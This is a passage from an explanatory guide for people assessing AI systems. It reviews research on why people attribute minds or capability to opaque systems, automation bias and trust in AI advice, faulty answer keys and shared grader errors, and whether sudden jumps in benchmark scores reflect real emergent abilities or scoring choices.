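| Robot: humanlike mind (1–5) | 1.57 (mostly yes), 1.26 (mostly no) | 1.87 |
| Robot: efficiency (1–5) | 3.29 (mostly yes), 2.84 (mostly no) | 2.89 |

In both experiments, less predictable behaviour went with higher ratings for mind. The ratings were low throughout, though, so few participants probably thought that an alarm clock was conscious. The robot that said yes and no equally often scored reliably higher than the one that mostly said no, but not reliably higher than the one that mostly said yes. In the gadget experiment, users also couldn't control a gadget that chose for itself, and participants noticed this, so it is hard to say whether they were reacting to the loss of control or to unpredictability.

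Waytz and colleagues repeated the gadget experiment with 23 people in a brain scanner. Rating the unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in an area at the front of the brain that is also active when people think about other people's minds. This is some evidence that "a mind of its own" was more than a figure of speech, but the area has other functions too, such as processing rewards.

The researchers tested the wish for mastery directly by showing 63 people the same videos of a household robot and offering some of them a dollar for each correct prediction of what it would do next. Those offered money rated the robot higher for mind (2.20 against 1.65 on a seven-point scale). They also rated it slightly more efficient, so the incentive may have raised their opinion of the robot more generally, though the difference in efficiency ratings narrowly missed statistical significance.

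The sixth study asked whether attributing a mind to a thing makes it seem easier to understand. Forty-two people watched short videos of a puppy, a robot with a face, the alarm clock Clocky and some moving geometric shapes. Each person had to describe two of these as if they were human and the other two objectively, as a behaviourist would. People felt that they understood and could predict the humanized ones better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers did not test whether they actually could. An assessor who finds that a system makes more sense as a scheming or brilliant person may have the same feeling, and would have to test some predictions to find out whether it is justified.

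None of these experiments shows that people mistake unpredictability for competence. Participants rated how much each gadget seemed to have a humanlike mind, and the gadgets that seemed to have more of one also seemed less efficient. This makes sense, since people want an alarm clock to do what it is set to do. So someone who sees a mind in a system won't necessarily think it works well. People may confuse having a mind with competence more easily in a chatbot than in an alarm clock, because only people used to hold conversations, but these experiments didn't test that.

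### Does opacity make a system seem more capable?

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who knew less about AI thought it less capable. The researchers gave 1,000 people a 17-question test about AI, then asked whether AI seemed magical, whether it filled them with awe, how much they welcomed AI products, and how capable it was of seven tasks, including composing a song, driving a car and writing a news article. If people generally mistook inscrutability for capability, those who knew least about AI might be expected to think it most capable.

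People with lower scores found AI more magical and awe-inspiring and were slightly keener on AI products. They also rated it less capable and feared it more. In the fitted results, someone with five fewer right answers would rate AI about 0.65 points higher for magic on a seven-point scale, but about 0.35 points lower for capability. A further study of 1,006 people suggests that the sense of magic is linked to tasks that seem to need human qualities. Less knowledgeable people were more willing to let AI do those tasks, while more knowledgeable people were more willing to let it do tasks that seemed to need only things like logic or calculation.

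These results count against the simplest account, in which ignorance leads to wonder and wonder leads to a high estimate of capability. But they don't rule out that people infer capability from opacity. Knowledgeable people may rate AI highly because they have heard about more of its achievements, which would hide any effect of mystery. Average differences between people also don't show how an individual judges a system after seeing a baffling result.

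A better test is to explain a system to some people and not to others. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant's panel beside it. The assistant performed either one function or three, and about half the participants also saw a box headed "Why this analysis" that gave a brief rationale for its output. If opacity made the assistant look cleverer, the rationale should have lowered its ratings for intelligence. The researchers had predicted that it would raise them, but the estimated effect was close to zero.

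This is the closest of these studies to a direct test, but it was a weak one. A quarter of the people who saw the rationale said afterwards that there hadn't been one. A short rationale also tells the reader little about how a language model works, so the assistant's workings were still opaque. Showing three functions instead of one didn't reliably change perceived intelligence either, so it may be hard to shift people's ratings in one brief encounter. Mao and colleagues cite an earlier driving-simulator study in which greater transparency increased perceived intelligence, which is also the opposite of what we would expect if people inferred intelligence from opacity.

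The clearest case of opacity improving people's opinion of a system involves a much simpler program. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) built an "E-meter" that judged how positive or negative a piece of writing was. It added up scores for individual words, drawn from 600 that had predicted people's moods in earlier data. Forty-one people wrote at least 100 words each about an emotional experience. Some saw only a dial with the overall verdict. The rest also saw each word coloured according to its score, which revealed nearly everything about how the program worked.

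Showing the workings through coloured words made the system seem less accurate when its verdict matched the writer's own view, but more accurate when the two were further apart. When they agreed exactly, the fitted average for perceived accuracy was about 7.0 with the dial alone and 5.6 with coloured words. When they differed by two points, the averages were about 3.5 and 4.2.

The satisfied users had good reasons to be put off. One had written "I was not thrilled" and saw the program count "thrilled" as very positive. The program's predictions were mediocre, with an average error of about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The dial alone hid such faults from people who agreed with its result. It also let people overestimate what the program could do. In a smaller, earlier study, one participant who saw only the dial thought it might be responding to their tone of voice, although the program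 used only typed words.

Springer and Whittaker asked about accuracy, not intelligence, and their sample of 41 people is small for an effect that runs in two directions. Still, their result suggests why the other findings disagree. An explanation can expose a weakness, excuse one, or make a system look thoughtful, so there's no reason to expect that hiding the mechanism will always raise or always lower people's opinions. People do sometimes mistake inscrutability for capability, as Kasparov did when he resigned game two, but how often this happens is still unknown, so an assessor shouldn't assume that every strong impression is an example of it.

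### Tracing an impression to its source

The easiest check is to start by writing down what prompted the impression. The note should include what the system did, what the assessor had expected, and why the difference seemed impressive. This helps distinguish a failure to understand ("It played a move and I can't see the point of it") from an achievement ("It solved a problem that had defeated two colleagues, and I checked the solution"). If the assessor writes only "It's uncanny", the next step is to find the specific output that seemed uncanny.

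A user can often test a specific note by changing the input. ELIZA's user might have written, "It saw a connection between bullies and my boyfriend." She could then have repeated the conversation, typing "Turnips" in place of "Bullies". Unless the script had a rule for turnips, the program would again have printed some stored remark about the boyfriend. If the reply had depended on the word's meaning, it would have changed. Today's language models would pass this test easily, so it would not undermine the impression that they had followed the conversation.

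The assessor should then check the impression against a scored test. Weizenbaum proposed a suitable standard in 1966, when he wrote that the crucial test of understanding is the ability "to draw valid conclusions" from a conversation, not the ability to keep it going. An assessor could describe a family's relationships to a system, ask 20 new questions whose answers follow from the description, and write down the expected score before starting. ELIZA would fail almost completely, because it discards nearly everything the user types. If the assessor expects 18 right answers and the system gives 9, the impression must have come from something other than this ability, and the note may show what. A system whose flat prose led the assessor to expect a low score may also get all 20 right.

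When work has no answer key, someone who doesn't know its source can rate it. The assessor might mix the system's reports with reports by people and by a much simpler program, put them all in the same format, and give them to a specialist in the subject. The ratings of the simpler program's reports show how generous the specialist is. This matters because, as Springer and Whittaker note, earlier experiments found that people can judge even random output to be moderately accurate. For a conversation, having someone read only the system's half also helps. Much of ELIZA's half consists of lines such as "In what way" and "Your father", which are unimpressive without the user's contributions.

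With enough raters, an assessor can estimate how much knowing the source affects ratings. Suppose one group knows which reports came from an AI system and gives them an average of 7.8 out of 10, while another group rates the same reports without knowing and gives them 6.5. If the assessor assigned raters to the groups at random and there were enough of them to rule out chance, knowing the source added 1.3 points. On Sperber's account, the guru effect depends on trust in the author, so hiding the author should weaken it. Fluent writing may still impress blind raters, and they can't vouch for claims they can't check. If the second group gives the higher average, the raters who knew the source marked the reports down because they came from an AI system.

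## Keeping trust in automation out of the assessment

Assessors may accept an AI system's answers without checking them even when they have no strong impression that it is intelligent. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to make errors of commission, in which they act on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. An assessor might make the first kind by passing a wrong answer because it came with a confident explanation, and the second by reading only the transcripts that a monitoring program flags and missing failures in the others.

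### The flight simulator experiment

Researchers first studied automation bias in aviation. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. Skitka set out the full design in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

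Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge reached its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers warned them that the aid sometimes made mistakes, but said the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

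Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, though they could have caught every one by checking the gauges or the map. Overestimating the aid doesn't explain these errors, because the students who used it guessed on average that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

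Overall, the students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others, so depending on the aid was a reasonable way to fly the simulator. An assessor who wants to know how often the aid fails should not depend on it, because doing so causes errors in the very cases where the aid fails.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the same pilots said the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

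Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed such experiments and attributed the errors to how people divide their attention. When manual tasks compete with an automated one for someone's attention, the person stops watching the automated one closely. The students' joystick task, for instance, was continuous. People can also follow a wrong prompt after looking at the contradicting evidence, because they discount it or don't take it in. A grader with 200 answers to mark by the evening is therefore at risk of these errors even with the reference solutions open on the desk.

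### Wrong advice from language models

The simulator's aid gave one-line instructions, but a language model gives reasons and answers follow-up questions, which could make its mistakes easier or harder to notice.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports a series of experiments that asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that the language model giving advice nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In one study, they declined 44% of the time without access to AI advice and 3% of the time with it. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence more than doubled.

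Financial incentives helped a little. When people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, those with AI advice got 17% right, about half the 33% that people got without it. These figures show what can happen when AI advice is wrong, which an assessor has to be ready for. They don't measure how much harm the advice does in ordinary use, where most of it may be right.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people learn how reliable a model is by talking to it. Participants answered 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for a particular answer, which was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

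When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate model 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-right model persuaded people 38% of the time and the always-wrong model 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. People had learned nothing useful from the conversations alone about which model to trust. An assessor who has spent an afternoon talking to a system may be in the same position, unless they could check some of its answers.

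Expertise offers some protection against following wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the proportion of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy West Point followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public.

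Not every study finds automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. All four had specialists doing tasks like their own work, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

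### Does opacity itself increase reliance?

People might rely more on an opaque system because they can't see anything in its method to object to, but they might also rely on it less. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, list lower trust among the possible effects of opacity, but they offer an argument rather than an experiment.

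Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the question in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some saw the model as a black box that gave only a predicted price. Others saw the whole formula, which in its simplest version started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Everyone saw the same prediction for all but one of the apartments, so any difference in their behavior on those apartments came from how the researchers presented the model.

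People who saw the simple formula were better at guessing what the model would predict for ten ordinary apartments, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight variables. Everyone then saw an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high because of the bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

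A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. The researchers suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the strange combination of rooms, and the other two experiments fit that explanation. The difference disappeared when people estimated every price before seeing the model, and when a message warned them that the apartment was unusual.

So hiding the mechanism did not make people rely on this model more. The result may not carry over to language models, because they have no equally simple formula to show people. Participants in the first experiment had also compared ten of the model's predictions with real prices during practice, so they had some evidence of its accuracy.

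Whether people defer to an AI seems to depend more on how hard its answer is to check than on whether they understand its mechanism. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research with a similar pattern: explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. In practice, answers that are hard to check often come from systems that are hard to understand, as when an opaque network writes a report that nobody has time to check. People who defer to the report may then appear to do so because the network is opaque.

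### When people trust the machine too little

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. They called this algorithm aversion and attributed it to people losing confidence in a model more quickly than in a person after the same mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants the unusual apartments last to keep this reaction from affecting their results.

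People are more prone to automation bias when they are busy, when answers are hard to check and when they haven't yet seen the system fail. Algorithm aversion is more likely after a visible mistake. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) adds that it is often stronger in subjective, ethically charged or high-stakes tasks. But aversion isn't the default reaction to language models. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, people followed a language model's advice 83% of the time and another person's 65% of the time. Reliance on the models tended to start high and fall only when feedback exposed errors.

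The same people can trust a model too little in some cases and too much in others. In the first apartment experiment, participants would have been more accurate on the ordinary apartments if they had copied the model's predictions, but they stayed too close to its prediction for the apartment with three bathrooms.

The order of the answers could therefore affect a grader's marks. A system that blunders on the second question may get harsh marks for the next fifty, while one that starts with ten good answers may get generous marks on later ones. Giving each grader the answers in a different random order takes almost no effort and stops one early blunder from affecting every grader's marks.

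### People and models as graders

A grader who gets lost partway through an answer may assume that the steps they couldn't follow are sound. The results of Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that few graders in this position will volunteer that they don't know. A marking sheet can make it easier to admit this by offering "could not verify" alongside "right" and "wrong". A grader who reports 70 right answers, 10 wrong and 20 unverified gives a much more accurate picture than one who counts the unverified answers as right and reports 90.

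Evaluators often use another language model to grade answers, because it can mark thousands of them cheaply. If the grading model has a reliable reference answer, it only has to check whether two answers match. Without one, it has to work out the right answer itself, and it may make the same mistakes as the model it is grading, since developers train many models on similar data.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. The grading model marks those 80 as correct but makes the same mistake as the tested model on 12 of the other 20, so it reports a score of 92. A second grading model that makes the same mistakes would report the same score, and the assessor could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation.

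Work on *Physics* (2025), a collection of university-level problems, turned up mistakes that models shared. Its developers compared two related models and found 301 problems on which an automatic judge had marked both wrong. The two models had given the same answer to 168 of these, so the developers suspected the answer key. But when they worked through 122 of the problems independently, they confirmed an error in the key for only 6. In nearly all the others, the models had apparently made the same mistake, so either would probably have accepted the other's answer as correct.

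### When the answer key is wrong

That answer key was nearly always right, but when stronger models disagree with a key, the key is often at fault. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from experts in theoretical physics, along with the experts' solutions. They rewrote the problems so that every answer was a number or a list of numbers. This let them avoid using a language model to decide whether two formulas were equivalent, which they thought would introduce errors.

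OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to fail several problems. When the team consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer was right in each of these cases. With web search, its final score was 49 out of 50 on a single run. Someone who assumed Astra was wrong whenever it contradicted an expert would have underestimated it.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They had physicists re-examine answers that six well-known tests had marked wrong. In the three tests built from public exercises and exams, the physicists attributed 148 of 152 apparent model errors to a faulty question, answer key or grading program. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. On the physics questions in Humanity's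 Last Exam, a difficult test written by experts, the corrections raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol from 47% to 79%. The second score covers only the 116 of 202 questions that survived the review, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

One team found 6 faulty keys in 122 problems, while another blamed the test for 148 of 152 errors. The quality of the tests and graders explains part of the difference, but the strength of the models matters too, because a larger share of a stronger model's apparent errors comes from the test. Suppose a key is wrong on 5 questions out of 100, and a weak model gets 40 of the others wrong. The model and the key will disagree 45 times, and the key will be wrong in 5 of those cases, or 11%. A strong model that gets only one of the other questions wrong will disagree with the key 6 times, and the key will be wrong in 5 of those cases, or 83%.

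Audits like these can also leave a score too high. On four of the six tests, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong, so they would not have noticed a wrong answer that the grader had passed. Some experts used AI tools to solve the problems they contributed to TheoPhysEval, so an expert's solution and a tested model's answer could contain the same error.

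### Safeguards and their costs

General instructions to be careful achieve little. In a second simulator experiment, Skitka told some students that they *must* verify the aid's instructions, and added the word "Verify" to each instruction for half the participants. Neither measure reduced errors, nor did adding a second crew member. Explaining the two kinds of error to students beforehand reduced only one kind. These students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but missed just as many unannounced events.

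A better safeguard is for graders to commit to their own answer before they see the system's. This removed the difference between clear and black-box models in the apartment experiments, and *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance. However, it requires graders to do the task themselves. A typical TheoPhysEval problem would take a world expert up to about a day and other physicists considerably longer, so a team might do this only for a sample. A quicker version is to write down in advance some features that any right answer must have, such as its units or its value in a simple case.

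Other ways of making people think first can backfire. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several prompts meant to make people think critically about an AI system's plan. The group prompted about the plan's assumptions had the lowest accuracy.

An assessor can also measure a grader's deference by planting answers known to be wrong. Suppose a grader passes 6 of 20 planted errors and rejects 14 of the real answers. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, and the grader never rejects a right answer, then about 20 real answers were wrong and 6 of them got through. With only 20 planted errors, this estimate is rough, since the grader's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. Inventing convincing mistakes also takes skill, and someone has to remove them afterwards. Showing graders which planted errors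 they passed also gives them the kind of feedback that people needed in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

Blind grading guards against both automation bias and algorithm aversion, and it can reveal how much knowing the source affects ratings. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* cites experiments in which evaluators preferred texts labeled "human-written" to identical texts labeled "AI-generated", even when the labels were false. But someone has to remove phrases that give away the source, and graders cannot question the system about a doubtful step.

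When the system's answer conflicts with a grader's judgment or an answer key, the assessor should settle the matter with a check that doesn't depend on either side. They could substitute the answer back into the equation, run the code, calculate the number by another method, or show another specialist both answers without labels. Such checks take a lot of skilled labor. Ansari and colleagues had a large team of physicists, but on CritPt, a set of research-level problems, they could audit only 56 of 70 because they lacked the people and expertise.

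Checking only the disagreements would still miss cases where the system and the answer key are wrong in the same way, so the assessor should also check a random sample of the agreements. If 2 out of 40 are wrong, then roughly 5% of all the answers that matched the key are probably wrong, and the reported score should be lower.

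## Testing whether a sudden jump in scores is real

Some ways of scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, even when graders grade every answer accurately. Sometimes small models fail a task almost completely and a larger one does it well. People may then think that something inexplicable happened as the models grew, and call it intelligence.

### Scaling curves and emergent abilities

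A *scaling curve* shows how performance changes with a model's scale, which is usually its number of weights (also called parameters) or the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Each point is one model. The vertical axis shows the model's score, and the horizontal axis shows its scale, with each step typically multiplying the scale by ten.

Some of these curves, such as those for a language model's *loss*, are very smooth. The model gives a probability to every token, or fragment of text, that could come next. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next, averaged over a lot of text. A lower loss means better predictions. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) notes that curves for loss span more than seven orders of magnitude, so developers can often estimate a large model's loss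 before they train it.

On a scaling curve, however, scores on particular tasks can stay close to chance up to some model size and then rise well above it. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Extending the smaller models' scores in a straight line would not have predicted the rise.

One of their examples is a set of arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, until the version with 13 billion parameters did clearly better. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives figures for three-digit addition alone. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

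Wei and colleagues did not think a model had to reach a fixed size to succeed at a given task. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance, while the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. Better training data may explain PaLM's better results.

### From "unpredicted" to "intelligent"

The definition requires only that one forecasting method, extending the scores of smaller models, would have failed. People easily move from "nobody predicted this from the smaller models" to "nobody could have predicted this", then to "nobody can explain this", and finally to "something intelligent must have appeared". Each claim sounds like a paraphrase of the previous one but is stronger.

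Some of this drift appears in published papers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that many people took the idea of emergent abilities as evidence that nobody can forecast what models will do. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across several sciences, recalls that ChatGPT's release surprised researchers, as if the field had gone through a "phase transition", and credits Wei and colleagues with making this idea rigorous. But researchers' surprise at a product is different from a bend in a scaling curve. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) has "Emergent Intelligence" in its subtitle, although the definition it quotes from Wei and colleagues is about abilities.

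Yudkowsky objected to the word "emergence" in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), long before anyone applied it to language models. He accepts the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows it, as in "chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, according to quantum electrodynamics". He rejects "emergence" as an explanation by itself, because someone who learns that intelligence is emergent can make no new predictions about minds, yet feels less curious. He suggests deleting the word from a sentence, or replacing it with "magic", and checking whether the sentence still conveys as much.

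The test works well on claims about AI. For example, "The large model can add because addition emerged at 175 billion parameters" only restates the scores, which had already shown that the large model could add and that smaller ones mostly couldn't.

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* objects that the word "emergence" is informative because it conveys that a whole has properties its parts lack. That's true, and it is a reasonable way to describe a subject for research, but it doesn't explain how the parts produce the property. The word becomes a problem when someone offers it as that explanation. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, used "emergent" to describe the shape of a curve, and said plainly that there were few compelling explanations for it.

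### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed an explanation for sudden jumps in scores that requires no sudden change in the models. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

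| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the second row and the last, the model's accuracy on single tokens rises by 19 percentage points, while its score on whole answers rises from 11% to 90%. An evaluator who counted wrong tokens instead would see the count fall steadily.

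The same reasoning connects the score to the smooth curve for loss. If the loss on each token of the answer is ℓ, the probability of getting one token right is e^(−ℓ), and the probability of getting all ten right is e^(−10ℓ). Suppose the smallest of five models gets half its tokens right, and each model after it is ten times the size of the one before and has half the loss. Their scores on whole answers are then about 0.1%, 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%. The loss halves at every step, but the smallest model seems unable to do the task and the largest does it fairly well.

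The figures for three-digit addition look much less dramatic when converted to accuracy per digit. If each answer had four digits and the model's errors were independent, then getting 1%, 8% and 80% of answers right would correspond to getting about 32%, 53% and 95% of digits right. Accuracy per digit would have risen by 21 points when the model roughly doubled in size and by another 42 points when it grew thirteenfold, which is a smaller average gain per doubling.

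Errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that fails to carry a one may get several digits wrong together. In the extreme case where an answer's tokens are always all right or all wrong, a model that gets 90% of its tokens right also gets 90% of its answers right, and this explanation of the jump fails. Researchers therefore have to measure how much of a particular jump it explains.

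Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets half its tokens right gives a perfect ten-token answer about once in 1,000 tries. On a test of 100 questions, it will score zero about nine times in ten, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.90. The evaluator then records that the model can't do the task, although it very occasionally succeeds and a slightly better model would succeed more often.

Multiple-choice scores can jump for a different reason. A model usually gets the point if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. Suppose every question has two options, and one model always gives the right option a probability of 45%, while a slightly larger model always gives it 55%. The smaller model scores 0% and the larger one scores 100%. Real questions vary in difficulty, so real jumps are less extreme, but a small change in probability can still turn many wrong answers into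 right ones at once.

Gaps in size between the tested models also make a curve look steep. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to four GPT-3 models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. Any improvement between those two sizes shows up as a single jump.

### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first had the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only entirely correct answers, accuracy on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. They then scored the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct them, and the models improved smoothly with size. When they went back to all-or-nothing scoring but generated many more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as p¹⁰ would suggest.

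The team next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many contributors, which had supplied most of the reported jumps. Wei had compiled a list of these jumps by hand. They appeared under only four of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, and over 92% were under two of those, multiple-choice scoring and exact match with the reference answer. This percentage is weak evidence by itself, because those are also very common ways to score a test. The team's check on LaMDA is stronger evidence. When they took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice score had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth.

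Some of the reported jumps could also be luck. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families make roughly 88,000 curves (the paper puts the number at about a million), and a few would probably show a jump by chance.

Finally, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. One family of networks learned to compress and reconstruct small photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the team invented a score that counted only photographs reconstructed to within a fixed error, larger networks suddenly seemed to acquire the ability. Two other families, one classifying handwritten characters and the other handwritten digits, also improved gradually with size, but their scores jumped when the team gave credit only for getting several in a row right.

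These last experiments prove that scoring alone can create a jump, but they can't show that it created every jump in language models. The paper says these models may have real emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less careful in an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, where he said the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

Wei and colleagues considered part of this explanation in 2022. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed flat. But they thought the lack of partial credit could explain the jumps only partly, at best, because jumps also occur on tasks where the answer is a single choice. Schaeffer and colleagues' point about multiple-choice scoring answers this objection, at least in principle.

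### When only the whole answer is useful

One reply to Schaeffer and colleagues is that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a bank transfer needs the whole account number to be right.

The same goes for long tasks. Suppose an AI system has to take 100 steps to repair a program, and any mistake ruins the result. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it succeeds in about 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds in about 90%. This matters to someone deciding whether to hand over the work, because the system has gone from usually failing to usually succeeding, even though its skill at single steps hardly seems to have changed. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people care about.

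So a jump can be important without being mysterious, since anyone who had measured the accuracy per step could have predicted it. Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists still doubt that the work fully dispels the idea of emergence, and experimental evidence supports them.

### Thresholds in training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by their training loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss did about equally well, regardless of their size or amount of training text.

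On eight of the 12 sets, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in both languages, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Scores then rose gradually rather than jumping, but the improvement could not have been predicted from scores at higher losses. The 2.2 threshold applies only to this experiment, because loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens.

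The team then rescored the exam questions with smooth measures. The probability that models assigned to the right option showed the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, as Schaeffer and colleagues would have expected, but Du and colleagues argue that this didn't mean the models were getting better at answering the questions.

An example illustrates their reason. Each question has four options, and on this version of the Brier score lower is better. A model that knows nothing about the subject and gives every option 25% scores 0.75. A model that knows just as little but puts 70% on a random option and 10% on each of the others scores about 1.02 on average. If training makes the second model less confident, so that it also gives every option 25%, its score improves to 0.75 even though it still knows nothing about the subject.

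This is a good objection to treating any smooth curve as proof that an ability grew gradually. It doesn't show that the original jumps on arithmetic were real, since Schaeffer and colleagues showed that small models beat chance on those tasks. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) sensibly concludes that evaluators have to compare a metric with a baseline suited to the task, and that the metric's smoothness doesn't settle whether a jump is real.

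### Luck in training

Nearly all scaling curves have one model at each size, because training large models is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the *random seed*, which determines things like the starting weights and the order of the training examples. In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

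At many sizes, some models could add the longer numbers well and others could hardly do it at all, with few in between. As the models got larger, the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success, but the proportion of successful models rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could get a sudden jump or a fairly straight line, depending on the random seed.

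Suppose a model's chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing sizes, and someone trains one model at each size. With these invented figures, the results will show a single clean switch from failure to success about 54% of the time. The switch could come after the first, second or third model, even though the chance of success rises by the same amount at each step.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scores with a smooth measure based on loss. This counts against the view that better metrics will turn every jump into a predictable curve, and also against the view that an ability switches on at a particular size. Models did need a minimum size to learn to add longer numbers, but that minimum was well below the size at which most models learned to do it.

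The team saw similar groups in a larger language model. They erased part of a trained model with half a billion parameters, retrained it from 80 different seeds, and gave the resulting models a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When exam questions made up 10% of the training text, one group of models scored close to 0%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because they had not learned to reply in the multiple-choice format. The others scored 25% or more. Much of the difference came from knowing how to answer in that format, but someone who saw only one model from each group might think the higher-scoring one had acquired a great deal of knowledge.

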